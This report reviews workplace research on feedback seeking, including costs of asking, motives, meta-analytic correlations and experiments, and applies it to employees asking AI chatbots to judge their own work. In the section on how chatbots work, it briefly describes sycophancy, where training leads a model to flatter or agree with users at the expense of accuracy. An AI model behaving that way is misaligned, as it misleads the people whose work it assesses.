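# What workplace research on feedback seeking predicts about relying on AI to judge one's work

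## What does it mean to seek feedback, and to seek it from an AI?

Feedback seeking is the deliberate effort to find out how correct or adequate one's work or behaviour is. Suppose an analyst has drafted a project proposal that goes to a funding committee next week. She thinks the case for the project is strong but is less sure about the budget. She could show the draft to her manager, who knows what the committee likes and also writes her annual review. She could ask a colleague, who would probably read it if he has time. Or she could paste it into a chatbot and have comments within a minute. Organizational psychologists have studied how people seek feedback from managers and colleagues for more than forty years. They know much less about how people seek it from chatbots, so the question is how much of what they learned about human judges applies to AI.

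Research on feedback seeking dates from *Feedback as an individual resource* (1983), by Susan Ashford and L. L. Cummings. Earlier research treated feedback mainly as a tool organisations use to raise performance, according to Herd (1987), in *Managerial Feedback Seeking Behavior in Relation to Feedback Discrepancies*. Ashford and Cummings instead described employees who seek feedback because it helps them with their own goals. These employees ask for it outright, and they also seek it by "actively attending to evaluations from others", a phrase quoted from the paper by Joughin, Boud and colleagues (2020), in *What can higher education learn from feedback seeking behaviour in organisations?*. *To Seek or Not to Seek* (Ashford, De Stobbeleir and Nujella, 2016) describes the change as one from the annual performance review to everyday interactions at work. Supervisors seldom hold a formal review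 more than once a year, and people at every level are reluctant to volunteer feedback in between, as Ashford and Northcraft (1992) point out in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, so an analyst with a deadline next week has to seek it.

### Asking, watching, and what they cost

In the 1983 model, she can do so in two ways. Inquiry means asking someone directly. Monitoring means inferring the answer from what other people do and say, and Herd describes two forms of it. The analyst can watch how others react to her (her manager skims the summary and changes the subject), or she can compare her work with theirs, for instance by reading the proposal that won funding last year. With a chatbot, nearly all feedback seeking is inquiry, because the chatbot reacts only to what she types. She can still do something similar to comparison by having the chatbot write a proposal and reading it alongside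 hers.

Finding out has a price. Ashford and Cummings counted three costs, of effort, of face and of inference. Later writers added a cost to the ego, which Joughin and colleagues trace to a 2003 paper by Don VandeWalle. Names vary from paper to paper, but the costs come to these:

- **Effort cost**, the trouble of asking. The manager is travelling and has not followed the project, so he would need half an hour of background before he could say anything useful.
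- **Image cost**, looking weak to others. A question about the budget tells him that she is unsure about budgets.
- **Ego cost**, being hurt by the answer. This one remains even if nobody else ever hears it.
- **Inference cost**, the risk of misreading the answer. Monitoring is the more exposed to it, because a changed subject can mean boredom or a train to catch. Inquiry has it as well: if the colleague says "looks great", she still has to work out whether he is being kind.

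She also considers what she expects to gain, which depends a good deal on source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy she takes the giver of feedback to be. In the cost-value account, people seek feedback when they expect its usefulness to outweigh the costs of getting it. Anseel, Lievens and Levy (2007), in *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior*, illustrate this with a newcomer who badly needs to know how things are done but does not want new colleagues to notice. Of the 40 empirical studies they reviewed, 22 used this theory to explain their results, but only four measured the perceived costs and values directly. Those four supported the theory, but they are limited evidence for an idea that so much of the field takes for granted.

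Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle (2003), in *Reflections on the looking glass*, sorted two decades of research on feedback seeking by three motives. The instrumental motive is to reach a goal, here to get the project funded. The ego-based motive is to protect one's opinion of oneself, and it mostly keeps people from asking. The image-based motive is to protect or improve one's image in the organisation. It too usually keeps people from asking, but an analyst who already knows that her proposal is excellent may ask her manager for comments just so that he reads it.

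Anseel and colleagues argue that the instrumental motive combines the wish to assess oneself accurately with the wish to improve, which social psychologists treat as separate motives. They also add self-verification, the wish to have one's existing view of oneself confirmed, which workplace research had left out. These distinctions matter when a chatbot is one possible source of feedback. A list of edits with no honest verdict can serve an analyst well if she wants a better proposal, but not if she wants to know whether to submit this year or wait until next.

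### Feedback as a comparison

Feedback from any source compares the analyst's draft with something. Kahmann and Mulder (2011), in *Feedback in Organizations*, quote the 1983 definition of feedback as information "that denotes how well individuals are meeting various goals". These goals serve as a standard, the level or kind of quality against which a person compares a piece of work. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of self-regulating systems. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, and acts on the difference. Herd describes a version for people, in which someone who notices a gap between the work and the goal can close it by changing either one. If the chatbot's feedback is that the budget is thin, the analyst can add detail or decide that proposals of this kind don't need a detailed budget.

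Herd tested whether people seek more feedback when there is a bigger gap between how they rate themselves and how others rate them. The participants were 153 middle managers in a large government agency, who had rated themselves at a workshop and received ratings from their supervisors and subordinates. Three months later, managers with bigger gaps reported no more feedback seeking than the rest. Those who attached more importance to their goal, or felt more uncertain about it, did report more. This was one agency and one questionnaire, but it suggests that a gap does not lead people to seek feedback unless they care about closing it.

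She can also learn from feedback what the standard is. Joughin and colleagues use the 1983 paper's distinction between referent information, about what the job requires, and appraisal information, about whether one is meeting the requirement. "The committee wants three years of costs" is referent information, and "your costs stop after one year" is appraisal. The manager can supply both because he has attended the committee's meetings. A chatbot can give her as many appraisals as she wants, but it bases them either on a requirement she typed in herself or on a general notion of what proposals look like.

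People also adopt the standards of those who judge their work. After a few years of hearing the same question from her manager, the analyst may check for three years of costs without thinking of him. Psychologists call this internalization, which means taking on someone else's standard so that it guides one's work when that person is absent. It is a large part of how people acquire evaluative judgment, the ability to tell how good their own or others' work is. A judge whose standard differs from hers could also change hers slowly, without her noticing, which is called standard drift. Heavy use of any single judge may also bring dependence, which means being less able or less willing to judge one's own work once the judge is gone. Across many people, it may bring homogenization, a fall in the variety of their work or of the values by which they judge it.

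### What a chatbot does with a draft

A chatbot like the one she would use runs on a large language model, which developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Further training, based partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes its replies follow instructions. The training text includes proposals and budgets, as well as reviews, examiners' reports and many arguments about what makes such work good. The model can therefore respond to a request to assess a draft as it does to any other text, by continuing it, and needs no special component for judging proposals. It can comment on a sonnet or a spreadsheet in the same way, and it will nearly always produce some comment, even when it lacks the information to support one. Because people often rate agreeable answers highly, training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or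 spare the user at the expense of accuracy. In the rest of this report, an AI judge is any AI system, usually a large language model, that a person asks to assess their own work.

*Driving Mechanisms and Impact Effects of Artificial Intelligence Feedback-Seeking Behavior* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines seeking feedback from AI as something people do proactively and consciously, and objects that most existing studies of AI feedback treat employees as passive recipients. Those studies concern feedback that employees didn't ask for, which the definition excludes. For example, an employer may install a system that scores calls or tracks deliveries, or a manager may have a chatbot draft the annual review. In a survey by the firm Headway, reported in TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026), 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback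 or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier put the share who used it for reviews at 41%.

When the analyst consults a chatbot herself, she picks the draft, the moment and the question, and she can close the window if she dislikes the answer. She can do none of this with a review that her employer generates, and her pay may depend on it. The subject here is feedback that people choose to seek. Evidence on imposed appraisal still helps with some questions, such as whether people believe a machine's assessment and whether their work improves after it, but it cannot show who would have asked for feedback. An awkward case falls in between, where she chooses to ask for feedback but not from an AI, because she asks her manager to read the proposal and he pastes it into a chatbot and forwards the result.

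### How many people do this

Nobody seems to have a good count of how often workers have AI judge their work, but the available surveys measure related habits. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that half of the 23,700 US employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 had used AI at work at least a few times in the previous year. A MyIQ survey of more than 22,000 employees in ten regions, run in June and July 2026, is more relevant. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of regular AI users now take questions to a chatbot that they would previously have asked a colleague, and that 59% of workers ask colleagues for second opinions less often than they did before using AI.

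MyIQ sells intelligence assessments and cognitive training, so it stands to gain if people worry that their judgement is weakening. The 74% also covers only regular users, so the share among all workers must be lower. Many of the diverted questions will have been requests for information, such as how to build a pivot table, rather than for feedback. The figure on second opinions is more relevant, although people who ask colleagues less are not necessarily asking a chatbot instead. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* similarly reports that half of the employees surveyed turn to AI for work on which they could have collaborated with a colleague or a boss.

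### From a finding to a prediction

Most of the workplace research predates chatbots and does not discuss them. To use it to make predictions about AI, one takes a finding about human judges, identifies the conditions that produced it, and checks whether an AI judge meets them.

In an experiment by Ashford and Northcraft, 67 undergraduates each played a manager working through ten office memos on a computer. After choosing a response to each memo, they could request feedback on it. Some students worked in a private cubicle, while others sat in a classroom between two observers, with a screen about ten feet across showing everything they did. Students asked for less feedback when people were watching.

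The feedback in this experiment came from a computer in every condition, so its source cannot explain the difference between them. The conditions varied in whether anyone could see the student ask. The large screen showed only that the student had requested feedback, not its contents. The experiment therefore does not show that people dislike asking other people, or that they will ask machines more for that reason.

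Whether the finding applies depends on whether anyone else can see the analyst's request. If she uses a chatbot on her own phone, nobody can, and the finding predicts that she will ask more freely than she would in front of her manager. If she uses a company account whose logs he can read, that prediction no longer applies. Both cases can be tested, but neither deserves much confidence, because the finding comes from 67 students whose careers were not at stake.

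Sully de Luque and Sommer (2000), in *The Impact of Culture on Feedback-Seeking Behavior*, note that the studies showing that people seek less feedback in public all took place in the United States, a shared condition that is easy to overlook. They suggest that a direct question which is ordinary in Rome might mean a loss of face in Taiwan. Predictions about chatbots based on these studies have the same cultural limit. Joughin and colleagues were cautious even about applying workplace findings to university students, who also seek feedback from humans. They thought the findings were useful for generating questions, but wanted separate research before anyone applied the answers to students.

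A finding also doesn't simply reverse when one of its conditions is missing. If the analyst avoids her manager partly because she might look weak and partly because she dreads hearing that the budget is hopeless, a private chatbot removes the risk of looking weak, but it can still tell her that the budget is hopeless.

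## Why do employees ask for feedback, and why do they hold back?

The cost-value account predicts that employees who think feedback is useful will seek more of it, and that those who see greater drawbacks in asking will seek less. *How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) tested both predictions in a meta-analysis, pooling the statistics from 69 articles. It included only studies that measured how often people sought feedback in a real workplace or a close simulation of one. It excluded studies of what people intended to do, because people often don't act on such intentions.

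The results are corrected correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things are unrelated. Questionnaires measure attitudes imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards 0, so the correction divides the observed correlation by estimates of how reliable the two measures are. For perceived value, the observed correlation with feedback seeking was .36, and dividing it by .92 and then by .89 gives .44. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which is about 19% at .44 and 3% at −.17.

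The table gives the main results, with the number of studies behind each in brackets.

| | All feedback seeking | Inquiry | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived value of feedback | .44 (8) | .29 (4) | .37 (4) |
| Perceived cost of feedback | −.17 (10) | −.25 (8) | −.01 (7) |
| Years in the organisation | −.19 (11) | −.19 (6) | −.21 (4) |
| Good relationship with the source | .17 (5) | .43 (3) | −.02 (1) |
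| Source credibility | .12 (5) | .22 (4) | .02 (3) |
| Role ambiguity | .00 (9) | −.02 (6) | .04 (6) |
| Uncertainty | −.12 (3) | −.18 (3) | −.09 (3) |
| Negative feedback already received | .26 (3) | .46 (1) | .11 (1) |

### Usefulness and cost

The correlation for perceived value supports the first prediction. The one for perceived cost is less convincing. It is negative on average, but the studies differed so much that the true correlation could be slightly positive in some workplaces, and the meta-analysts did not count the prediction as confirmed. The picture is much clearer when inquiry is separated from monitoring. Employees who see higher costs ask less but monitor just as much. This makes sense because the analyst reveals nothing by reading last year's winning proposal.

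The separation also narrows the gap between value and cost. For inquiry, the figures are .29 and −.25, with overlapping margins of error. Nearly all feedback seeking from a chatbot is inquiry, so these figures are a better guide to AI use than those in the first column, where value looks far more important than cost.

None of these numbers is very secure. The one for value comes from eight studies and about 1,500 people. Most of the measures are questionnaire scales, so the same employee often reports both how useful feedback is and how often she seeks it. Someone who likes to think of herself as open to criticism may score high on both. The correlations also don't show what causes what. An employee who got good advice after asking will probably value feedback more.

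The table suggests that people ask those they get on with, and that credibility matters less. But *Source Attributes and Feedback Seeking* (Tuckey, Brewer and Barnes, 2006) studied 298 employees of an Australian insurance company and a police organisation, and found no detectable link between how likely they were to ask and their supervisor's expertise, accessibility, power over rewards or relationship with them. All four had mattered in an earlier study by Vancouver and Morrison, in which 64 students read about 32 imaginary situations with different supervisors.

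Tuckey and colleagues think the results may differ because the students could compare supervisors, while most employees have only one. Expertise may therefore affect whom people ask more than whether they ask. A chatbot gives the analyst another source to choose from, so her opinion of its expertise could matter more than it did in the workplace studies.

The effort of asking is harder to isolate, because a helpful source can still be hard to reach. Whitaker, Dahling and Levy (2007), in *The Development of a Feedback Environment and Role Clarity Model*, describe a supervisor who gives excellent feedback and encourages questions but is so busy that staff have to book meetings well in advance. They surveyed 170 students with jobs, and their supervisors. Students who found their workplace supportive of feedback asked for it more. With coworkers, the strength of this link also depended on how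 much effort asking took.

### The trouble with uncertainty

The results for uncertainty fit poorly with the field's main explanation of feedback seeking, which was that people ask because they don't know how they are doing and want to find out. Morrison wrote in 1995 that reducing uncertainty was "the dominant motive behind feedback-seeking behavior", and Ashford had argued ten years earlier that someone completely certain of how others would judge her would have no reason to ask.

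Across nine studies in the meta-analysis, though, role ambiguity (not knowing what one's job requires) had no overall relation to feedback seeking. Employees who were more uncertain about whether good work leads to rewards such as promotion sought slightly less feedback.

One possible reason is that asking makes employees less uncertain. A survey taken at a single moment would then find that frequent askers feel fairly sure of themselves, even if doubt made them ask. The correlation also varies a lot around its average of zero. The meta-analysts estimate that it could range from about −.29 to .29 in different workplaces, which is consistent with Herd's managers reporting more feedback seeking when they felt uncertain about their goals.

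Anseel and Lievens (2007), in *The relationship between uncertainty and desire for feedback*, offer a different explanation. In their first study, people wanted feedback most when they were very uncertain or very certain. On this account, the very certain wanted confirmation of what they already believed, a motive called self-verification. Their second study found the same pattern for indirect feedback seeking. Direct asking fell as uncertainty rose, although this depended on whether people generally preferred to resolve uncertainty or to stay with what they already knew. So an analyst who has serious doubts about her budget may study other people's budgets without asking anyone about her own.

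Long-serving employees seek less feedback, usually on the explanation that they already know the job. But if doubt doesn't reliably lead people to ask, newcomers may ask more because asking is less likely to make them look bad, since nobody expects them to know everything yet. The meta-analysts also mention this possibility. If it is right, long-serving staff have the most to gain from a judge they can consult in private.

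### Asking in front of other people

Surveys can't show that the downsides of asking keep anyone from doing it, because people who rarely ask might only imagine those downsides. The office-memo experiment by Ashford and Northcraft is better evidence because they randomly assigned students to work in private or under observation. Students working in private requested feedback on an average of 6.5 of the ten memos. The average was 4.8 when the observers were supposedly there to learn the procedure and fix the computer, and 3.8 when students believed the observers were assessing what kind of person they were.

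Students also said afterwards that they had felt more nervous about asking when someone was watching, and this nervousness accounted for much of the difference. They were no more anxious about the task itself, so they probably weren't just hurrying to leave.

The experiment also tested whether students asked for feedback more often when they thought asking was normal. Before starting, some saw the record of a supposedly typical participant who had requested feedback nine times out of ten, and others saw the record of one who had requested it once. The first group asked 6.5 times on average and the second 2.7 times. Which record students saw explained about twice as much of the variation in asking as whether observers were present.

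Even students who believed that everyone asked for feedback still asked only 5.5 times in front of observers who were assessing them, compared with 7.9 times in private. If offices work the same way, seeing colleagues run their drafts through a chatbot could encourage the analyst as much as privacy does.

An earlier experiment, *The preservation of self in everyday life* (Northcraft and Ashford, 1990), found a weaker effect. Participants managed a portfolio of stocks and, with other participants present, handed in a coloured card when they wanted feedback. The audience reduced asking only marginally. Ashford and Northcraft later suggested that handing in a card revealed little about a person and that few people mind looking unsure about an unfamiliar task. This explanation is convenient but plausible. The analyst might happily ask a colleague how the new accounting software works and still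 avoid asking whether her budget makes sense, because she is supposed to be good at budgets.

### Good news, bad news and criticism

The 1990 experiment also provides evidence about ego cost, since participants who expected to have done badly asked for less feedback than those who expected to have done well. In their 2007 review, Anseel and colleagues explain this as a way of avoiding the drop in self-worth that bad news brings. Unfortunately, the people who avoid feedback are often those who most need it.

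Employees who have received more negative feedback also seem to seek more feedback. The meta-analysis found this pattern, but the size of the effect is unclear. The paper's text gives .46, while its table of overall results gives .26, from three studies. The text is probably wrong, because .46 is the figure for inquiry, from a single study of 387 people. The employees surveyed by Tuckey and colleagues also said they were somewhat more likely to ask for feedback after work they considered below average.

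However, the 2007 review cites two studies in which people sought less feedback after negative ratings. These findings could both be true if asking threatens people's egos most just before the first verdict. Once the manager has said that the budget is weak, the analyst has already heard the criticism, and a second question can get her some help. But none of these studies followed people closely enough to show this.

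The feedback people want also changes with experience. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach compared people's interest in positive feedback, about what they do well, and negative feedback, about mistakes and how to correct them. Among 87 students of French, beginners were equally interested in a teacher who emphasised strengths and one who emphasised mistakes. Advanced students preferred the teacher who emphasised mistakes, rating that teacher 5.45 on a seven-point scale and the other 4.25. When 81 students could choose whether an expert commented on their effective or ineffective environmental habits, 92% of those active in environmental groups chose the ineffective ones, compared with 74% of the others.

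The experts in these two studies may have differed from the novices in other ways, so Finkelstein and Fishbach also varied how expert people felt. They asked 73 women how often they had manicures. One version of the questionnaire offered answers up to once a week, which made most women feel like novices. The other offered answers up to "more than once every 2 years", which made the same habits look frequent. All the women who felt like experts then asked for criticism of their nail care, compared with 74% of those who felt like novices. In another study, 26 students who knew no German practised typing German texts, and the share asking for criticism rose from 50% after the first text to 82% after the sixth.

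Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that novices use feedback to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing and within their reach, so praise keeps them going. Experts, they argue, have already decided this and want to know how far they are from the goal.

But most novices also chose criticism, and the conditions made that easy. The comments were constructive, they came from a stranger or a computer, and nobody's job depended on them. This makes the studies a poor guide to what the analyst would ask her manager, but a better one to what she might ask a chatbot. The manicure study also shows that feeling like an expert is enough to make people want criticism. If a chatbot praises her proposals for a year, she may start asking it for harsher comments whether or not the proposals have improved.

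### What people are trying to achieve

People also differ in what they generally want from their work, which psychologists call goal orientation. Someone with a learning orientation wants to become more capable. A performance orientation is a concern with how capable one looks, and it comes in two forms, wanting to prove oneself and wanting to avoid failure. Most people probably have some of each.

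The cost-value account predicts that learners will seek more feedback because they have more use for it. They do, but the correlation in the meta-analysis is only .14. In theory, people with a performance orientation could seek either more feedback, because it can help them look good, or less, because it can expose a weakness. Their correlation was .20, slightly higher than for learners.

The early studies behind this figure did not distinguish people who want to prove themselves from people who want to avoid failure, and the meta-analysts suspect that the first group produces the positive result. The orientations' effects also vary between workplaces, so we should not conclude much from the difference between .14 and .20.

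Goal orientations seem to influence feedback seeking through the drawbacks and benefits people see in it. *A process model of goal orientation and feedback seeking* examined 240 students in a simulated job, who chose between feedback that would help them diagnose problems, comparisons with others, reassurance, and no feedback at all. Each orientation was associated with its own pattern of perceived drawbacks and benefits, which affected what students chose. Whitaker and Levy tested a related model on 202 pairs of working students and their supervisors. The model links goal orientation and the quality of the available feedback to how useful people think feedback is and how much they seek, and most of the results fitted it.

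The orientation also affects what people want to hear about their colleagues. Learners like to hear what others do well because they can copy it, according to a research summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2019). People who want to prove themselves prefer to hear what others do badly because it makes them look better by comparison.

People's goals should also affect whom they ask, although there is much less evidence on that. If the analyst mainly wants to learn, she would probably go to whoever can teach her most, which may well be the manager who knows the committee. If she wants to prove herself, she would probably also go to her manager, but with a draft she already knows is good. If she wants to avoid failure, she would probably avoid anyone whose opinion affects her career.

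Tuckey and colleagues tested part of this reasoning by checking whether employees who had done good work were especially likely to seek feedback from a supervisor who controls rewards. They found no such pattern, but again each employee had only one supervisor. If the reasoning holds, chatbots will attract people who fear failure, because asking a chatbot is private, and people who want to learn, if its comments are good. Chatbots should appeal least to people who want to prove themselves, because a chatbot's praise won't impress anyone at work.

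### Which costs a machine removes

Using a private chatbot removes most of the risk that asking for feedback will make the analyst look bad. It also takes less effort, since she can ask at midnight and doesn't have to wait for anyone, though she must still type in whatever the chatbot needs to know about the committee.

Criticism from an AI can still hurt a person's ego, so the 1990 finding on low expectations predicts that people who expect a bad verdict will keep avoiding it. Criticism from an AI might hurt less than criticism from a person, but none of the studies above compared the two.

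Asking a chatbot changes the inference cost, which is the difficulty of interpreting feedback. She no longer has to guess what it means that her manager skimmed the summary, because the chatbot answers in full sentences. But when it tells her that the proposal is strong, she has to work out whether it would have said so about almost any proposal, and what it was comparing hers with. Praise from a colleague of ten years is easier to interpret, because she knows how he sounds when he is being polite.

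The cost-value account therefore predicts that private access to an AI judge will make people ask more often, but how much more is hard to say. The −.25 for inquiry combines image and ego costs, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It also describes ordinary differences between employees who all faced some risk of looking weak, and removing that risk altogether is a bigger change than most of the surveys covered. The experiment with observers came closer to removing it, and privacy made a large difference there.

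The account also predicts that usefulness will matter more than image when the feedback comes from a machine. The survey figures alone support this only weakly, given the near-tie for inquiry. A better reason is that if asking carries almost no risk to anyone's image, that risk can no longer explain why some people ask more than others. Opinions about how useful a chatbot's comments are will still vary a great deal. Among people with equally private access, those who find the comments useful should therefore ask much more often than those who don't, while worrying about one's image should make little difference. If people who worry about their image still ask less, something other than the risk to their image was holding them back.

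It is harder to predict whether uncertain employees will ask AI for feedback, because Anseel and Lievens found that they ask less directly but did not establish why. A private chatbot should lead many of them to ask if they are afraid of showing their doubts to other people, but not if they are afraid of the answer.

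## Do people ask more readily when the judge is a machine?

Psychologists tested this with desktop computers in the early 1990s and found that people asked the computer for feedback more often than they asked a person. Research on chatbots mostly suggests the same, but most of it concerns requests for help rather than requests to have work judged. The prediction that people ask a machine more readily also holds only if nobody else can see the exchange.

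### Two experiments from 1993

In *Person- versus computer-mediated feedback*, Kluger and Adler (1993) found that people were more likely to request feedback from a computer than from a person. They compared six groups, three dealing with a person and three with a computer. In each set of three, one group got no feedback, one got it automatically, and one got it only on request.

People who received feedback from a person performed worse than people who had someone with them who gave no feedback, so another person's presence alone can't explain the difference. Feedback from either a person or a computer left people less motivated than no feedback.

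In *The Effects of Information Technology and the Perceived Mood of the Feedback Giver* (1993), Ang, Cummings, Straub and Earley compared three groups, who sought feedback face to face, from a person through a computer, or from the computer itself. Both computer groups asked more often than the face-to-face group. People also asked more often when the feedback giver seemed to be in a good mood, which employees don't need to check before using a chatbot.

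In *Effects of Information Technology on Feedback Seeking* (Ang, Straub and colleagues, 1991), people who reached a human judge through a computer asked for feedback more often than people who had to ask face to face, even though the judge knew who was asking. The paper gives e-mail as an example of this channel. Someone who receives an e-mail asking for feedback still learns that the sender is unsure, and can still think less of her for it, but the sender doesn't have to watch. This comparison doesn't show how much more a machine judge would add. If the analyst finds it easier to ask a chatbot than to ask her manager in person, part of the reason may be that she can type the request.

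The computers of the time were also very limited judges. They could count errors, compare answers with a stored key, and display prewritten text, but they couldn't assess a project proposal. In Ashford and Northcraft's office-memo experiment, a student who requested feedback got a deliberately neutral paragraph about the merits of every possible response to the memo. The paragraph was the same whichever response the student had chosen.

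The old computers could hardly embarrass anyone, but they weren't much use either. A chatbot comments on the analyst's own budget, which gives her more reason to ask and perhaps more reason to hesitate. Sun and colleagues predict that people will seek more feedback from an AI that seems human, because they will trust it more. They also cite the theory that people apply social rules to computers. If that theory is right, a very human-like chatbot could bring back some of the discomfort people avoided with the old computers. Their paper is a research proposal, and in 2025 they knew of no empirical work on why people seek feedback from AI or what happens when they do.

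### Help, advice and feedback

Several studies have since looked at why workers turn to AI, but most are about seeking help rather than feedback. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier definitions of help seeking as voluntarily approaching colleagues to solve a problem at work. Advice seeking means asking what to do before making a decision. The analyst seeks help when she asks how to link two spreadsheets, advice when she asks whether to request two years of funding or three, and feedback when she asks whether the finished budget is good enough.

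Making any of the three requests to a private chatbot poses less risk to her image, but some answers can hurt more than others. An assessment of the budget includes an opinion of her work, whereas instructions for linking spreadsheets don't. Someone who happily asks a chatbot for help may still avoid asking it to assess their work, so studies of help seeking probably overstate how readily people will ask an AI to judge them.

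Researchers don't always distinguish help seeking from feedback seeking. Chow and colleagues measured help seeking by asking whether participants would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Their imaginary tasks included searching for competitors' products and brainstorming, neither of which involves a verdict on finished work. Another task, called proofing, was to improve a draft, which is much closer to what the analyst wants.

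New employees also say they use AI mostly to seek help. In a survey reported in HCAMag's *New hires turn to AI over managers and HR during onboarding*, 55% had used it in their first 90 days to summarise long documents, 42% to understand unfamiliar software, and 20% to decode company acronyms or jargon. The use closest to feedback seeking was drafting or proofreading e-mails, at 52%, but that figure combines having the AI write with having it check.

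Sun and colleagues cite a survey of 8,000 people by the software company Oracle, in which more than half said they would rather seek feedback from AI than from a human manager. However, Oracle sells AI products to employers, and the survey measured a stated preference rather than behavior. The meta-analysis that tested the cost-value account reasonably excluded studies of intentions.

### Who turns to AI

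The best evidence on who prefers a machine comes from a University of Amsterdam study that Zhao conducted with Corine Boon, Armin Pircher Verdorfer and Deanne den Hartog, and describes in *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*. The researchers surveyed more than 400 newcomers (employees with less than six months in their organisation) in several waves. They examined how newcomers' performance orientations affected whether they sought help from colleagues or AI, and how each source helped them settle in.

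Newcomers who wanted to prove their competence were more likely to ask colleagues for help. Zhao argues this is because asking a colleague gets the work done and also shows initiative. Newcomers who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI, which Zhao calls a "safe and secret" option.

Help from AI let newcomers finish their work faster and make steady progress while they were still learning the job, whereas help from colleagues strengthened their social bonds and made them feel part of the organisation. Zhao suggests that asking also flatters colleagues a little, because it shows respect for what they know, and that newcomers get emotional support in return. She recommends asking AI first and then talking to a colleague, and warns that newcomers who replace colleagues with AI entirely may become isolated.

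Both links match what the workplace research predicted. Zhao doesn't report how people who mainly want to learn behave, so that part of the prediction remains open. The evidence comes from a survey, so something else, such as unfriendly colleagues, could make newcomers both afraid of looking incompetent and fond of AI. Zhao gives the direction of the links but not their size. A study of newcomers also can't show whether long-serving employees, who may have more to lose by asking, turn to AI even more.

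Some evidence suggests that ambitious people gain from asking in public. In their second study, Ashford and Northcraft had 312 college managers with supervisory duties read about Bob, who approached them after giving a presentation. Bob asked some of the managers for feedback and others for a copy of an article. When they knew him as a superior performer, asking for feedback improved their opinion of his character and potential. A strong employee who takes all her drafts to a chatbot gives up that benefit.

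Managers seem to feel something similar about their own requests. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating (or not) to machines*, asked 206 US managers how likely they would be to have an AI assistant collect feedback from their staff instead of asking in person. The managers were reluctant, even though the AI would only collect the feedback and the staff would do the judging. In three further studies, managers were also reluctant to use AI for other messages, mostly because they felt they ought to show staff that they cared. They were more willing to use a human assistant, and least willing to use an AI when the issue was sensitive.

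### Do the people who most fear judgement ask AI most?

The Amsterdam study suggests that people ask an AI for help more readily than they ask a person if they fear looking incompetent to others. No study seems to have tested whether people who fear the judgment itself ask an AI for feedback more or less than others do.

The older experiments don't settle this. Ashford and Northcraft expected people who are highly conscious of how others see them to cut back most on asking for feedback when observers were present, but found no such difference. They thought the public setting might have been strong enough to affect everyone. With only 67 students, they could also have missed a real difference. Kluger and Adler did find that how badly feedback from a person affected performance depended on people's self-esteem and self-consciousness. Some people therefore have more reason than others to prefer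 a computer, though this doesn't show that they realise it.

Sun and colleagues summarise a more recent study, by Pei and colleagues, which found that negative feedback from an AI can improve the performance of people concerned about saving face, by making them keener to learn and less inclined to brood about other people. Negative feedback may therefore be easier to use when it comes from a machine, at least for people like this. But the study's participants were given feedback, so the finding doesn't show that they would have asked for it.

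A machine can threaten people's opinion of themselves. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two large experiments with imaginary situations, in which uninvited AI help felt threatening and made people less willing to use the tool. An analyst who asks for comments on her budget might take them well, but resent the same comments if they appeared in the margin while she was still typing.

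Surveys may also miss some of the most fearful people. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites a finding by Ling and colleagues that people under-report their use of AI even in a university survey, where little is at stake. People who use a chatbot because they fear looking incompetent have a particular reason to hide it. If they do, the link that the Amsterdam team found is probably stronger than it looks.

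### Owing nobody a favour

Asking a machine for help does more than protect people's image. Zhai and Qu compared help from AI with help from human colleagues. According to Chow and colleagues' summary, people who got help from AI had more autonomy and felt less indebted, which led them to seek more help from AI later.

Indebtedness is a different deterrent from any that Ashford and Cummings listed. The analyst's colleague may think no less of her for asking and may give her a kind, clear answer. She still owes him an hour of reading, and he may ask for it in a week when she has no time. She probably feels less indebted to her manager, whose job includes commenting on her work. If indebtedness is what puts people off asking, AI should replace requests to colleagues more readily than requests to managers.

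HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* cites a survey in which 28% of Australian employees said one reason they use AI is that they don't want to bother a colleague. They may be considerate, embarrassed to ask, or too polite to say that the colleague is slow.

Autonomy should matter even more for feedback than for help. Advice from a manager is hard to ignore when he will see the next draft. The analyst can reject a chatbot's suggestion about the budget without explaining herself, which makes it safer to ask but also easier to keep only the comments she likes.

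Zhai and Qu's result suggests that using AI for help leads people to use it again. But in German experiments with imaginary situations, people who received feedback from an AI were less inclined to seek more of it than people who received it from a human. The two results may be compatible, because help is easier to check than feedback. The analyst can see whether her spreadsheets link, but whether she asks for feedback again depends more on whether she believes what she was told. Privacy and low effort may lead her to ask the chatbot for feedback the first time but not to ask again.

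People also don't always choose the machine for help. *Exploring Online Help-Seeking Tendencies* (2026) found that users who had trouble with an online service preferred human agents to service robots when they were using it for something practical, but had no clear preference when they were using it for pleasure. A project budget is practical, and if people think a human is more likely to solve the problem, they may accept some embarrassment to get that help.

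People who ask human judges for feedback tend to ask again. Temple University's *Seek and Ye Shall Find* describes research by Subodha Kumar and colleagues on about 11,000 exchanges of real-time feedback in four organisations. Employees who asked for feedback tended to get lower scores than those who received it without asking, but the comments they got were more detailed and more positive in tone. Those who asked were also more likely to ask again, even after a low score.

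It isn't clear why the scores were lower. People may ask for feedback when they know something went wrong, or colleagues may take the request as permission to be frank. Either way, asking a human through a company system can leave an employee with a lower score on her record, a risk she avoids by asking a chatbot on her own phone.

### When someone else can read the exchange

All of this assumes the exchange is private. On a company account that the employer can read, a chatbot may be less private than a colleague. Almog points out that advice from a colleague in a meeting is hard to trace afterwards, while AI recommendations leave a lasting record that others can inspect. Some companies also put AI into shared workspaces, where colleagues can see the questions and answers.

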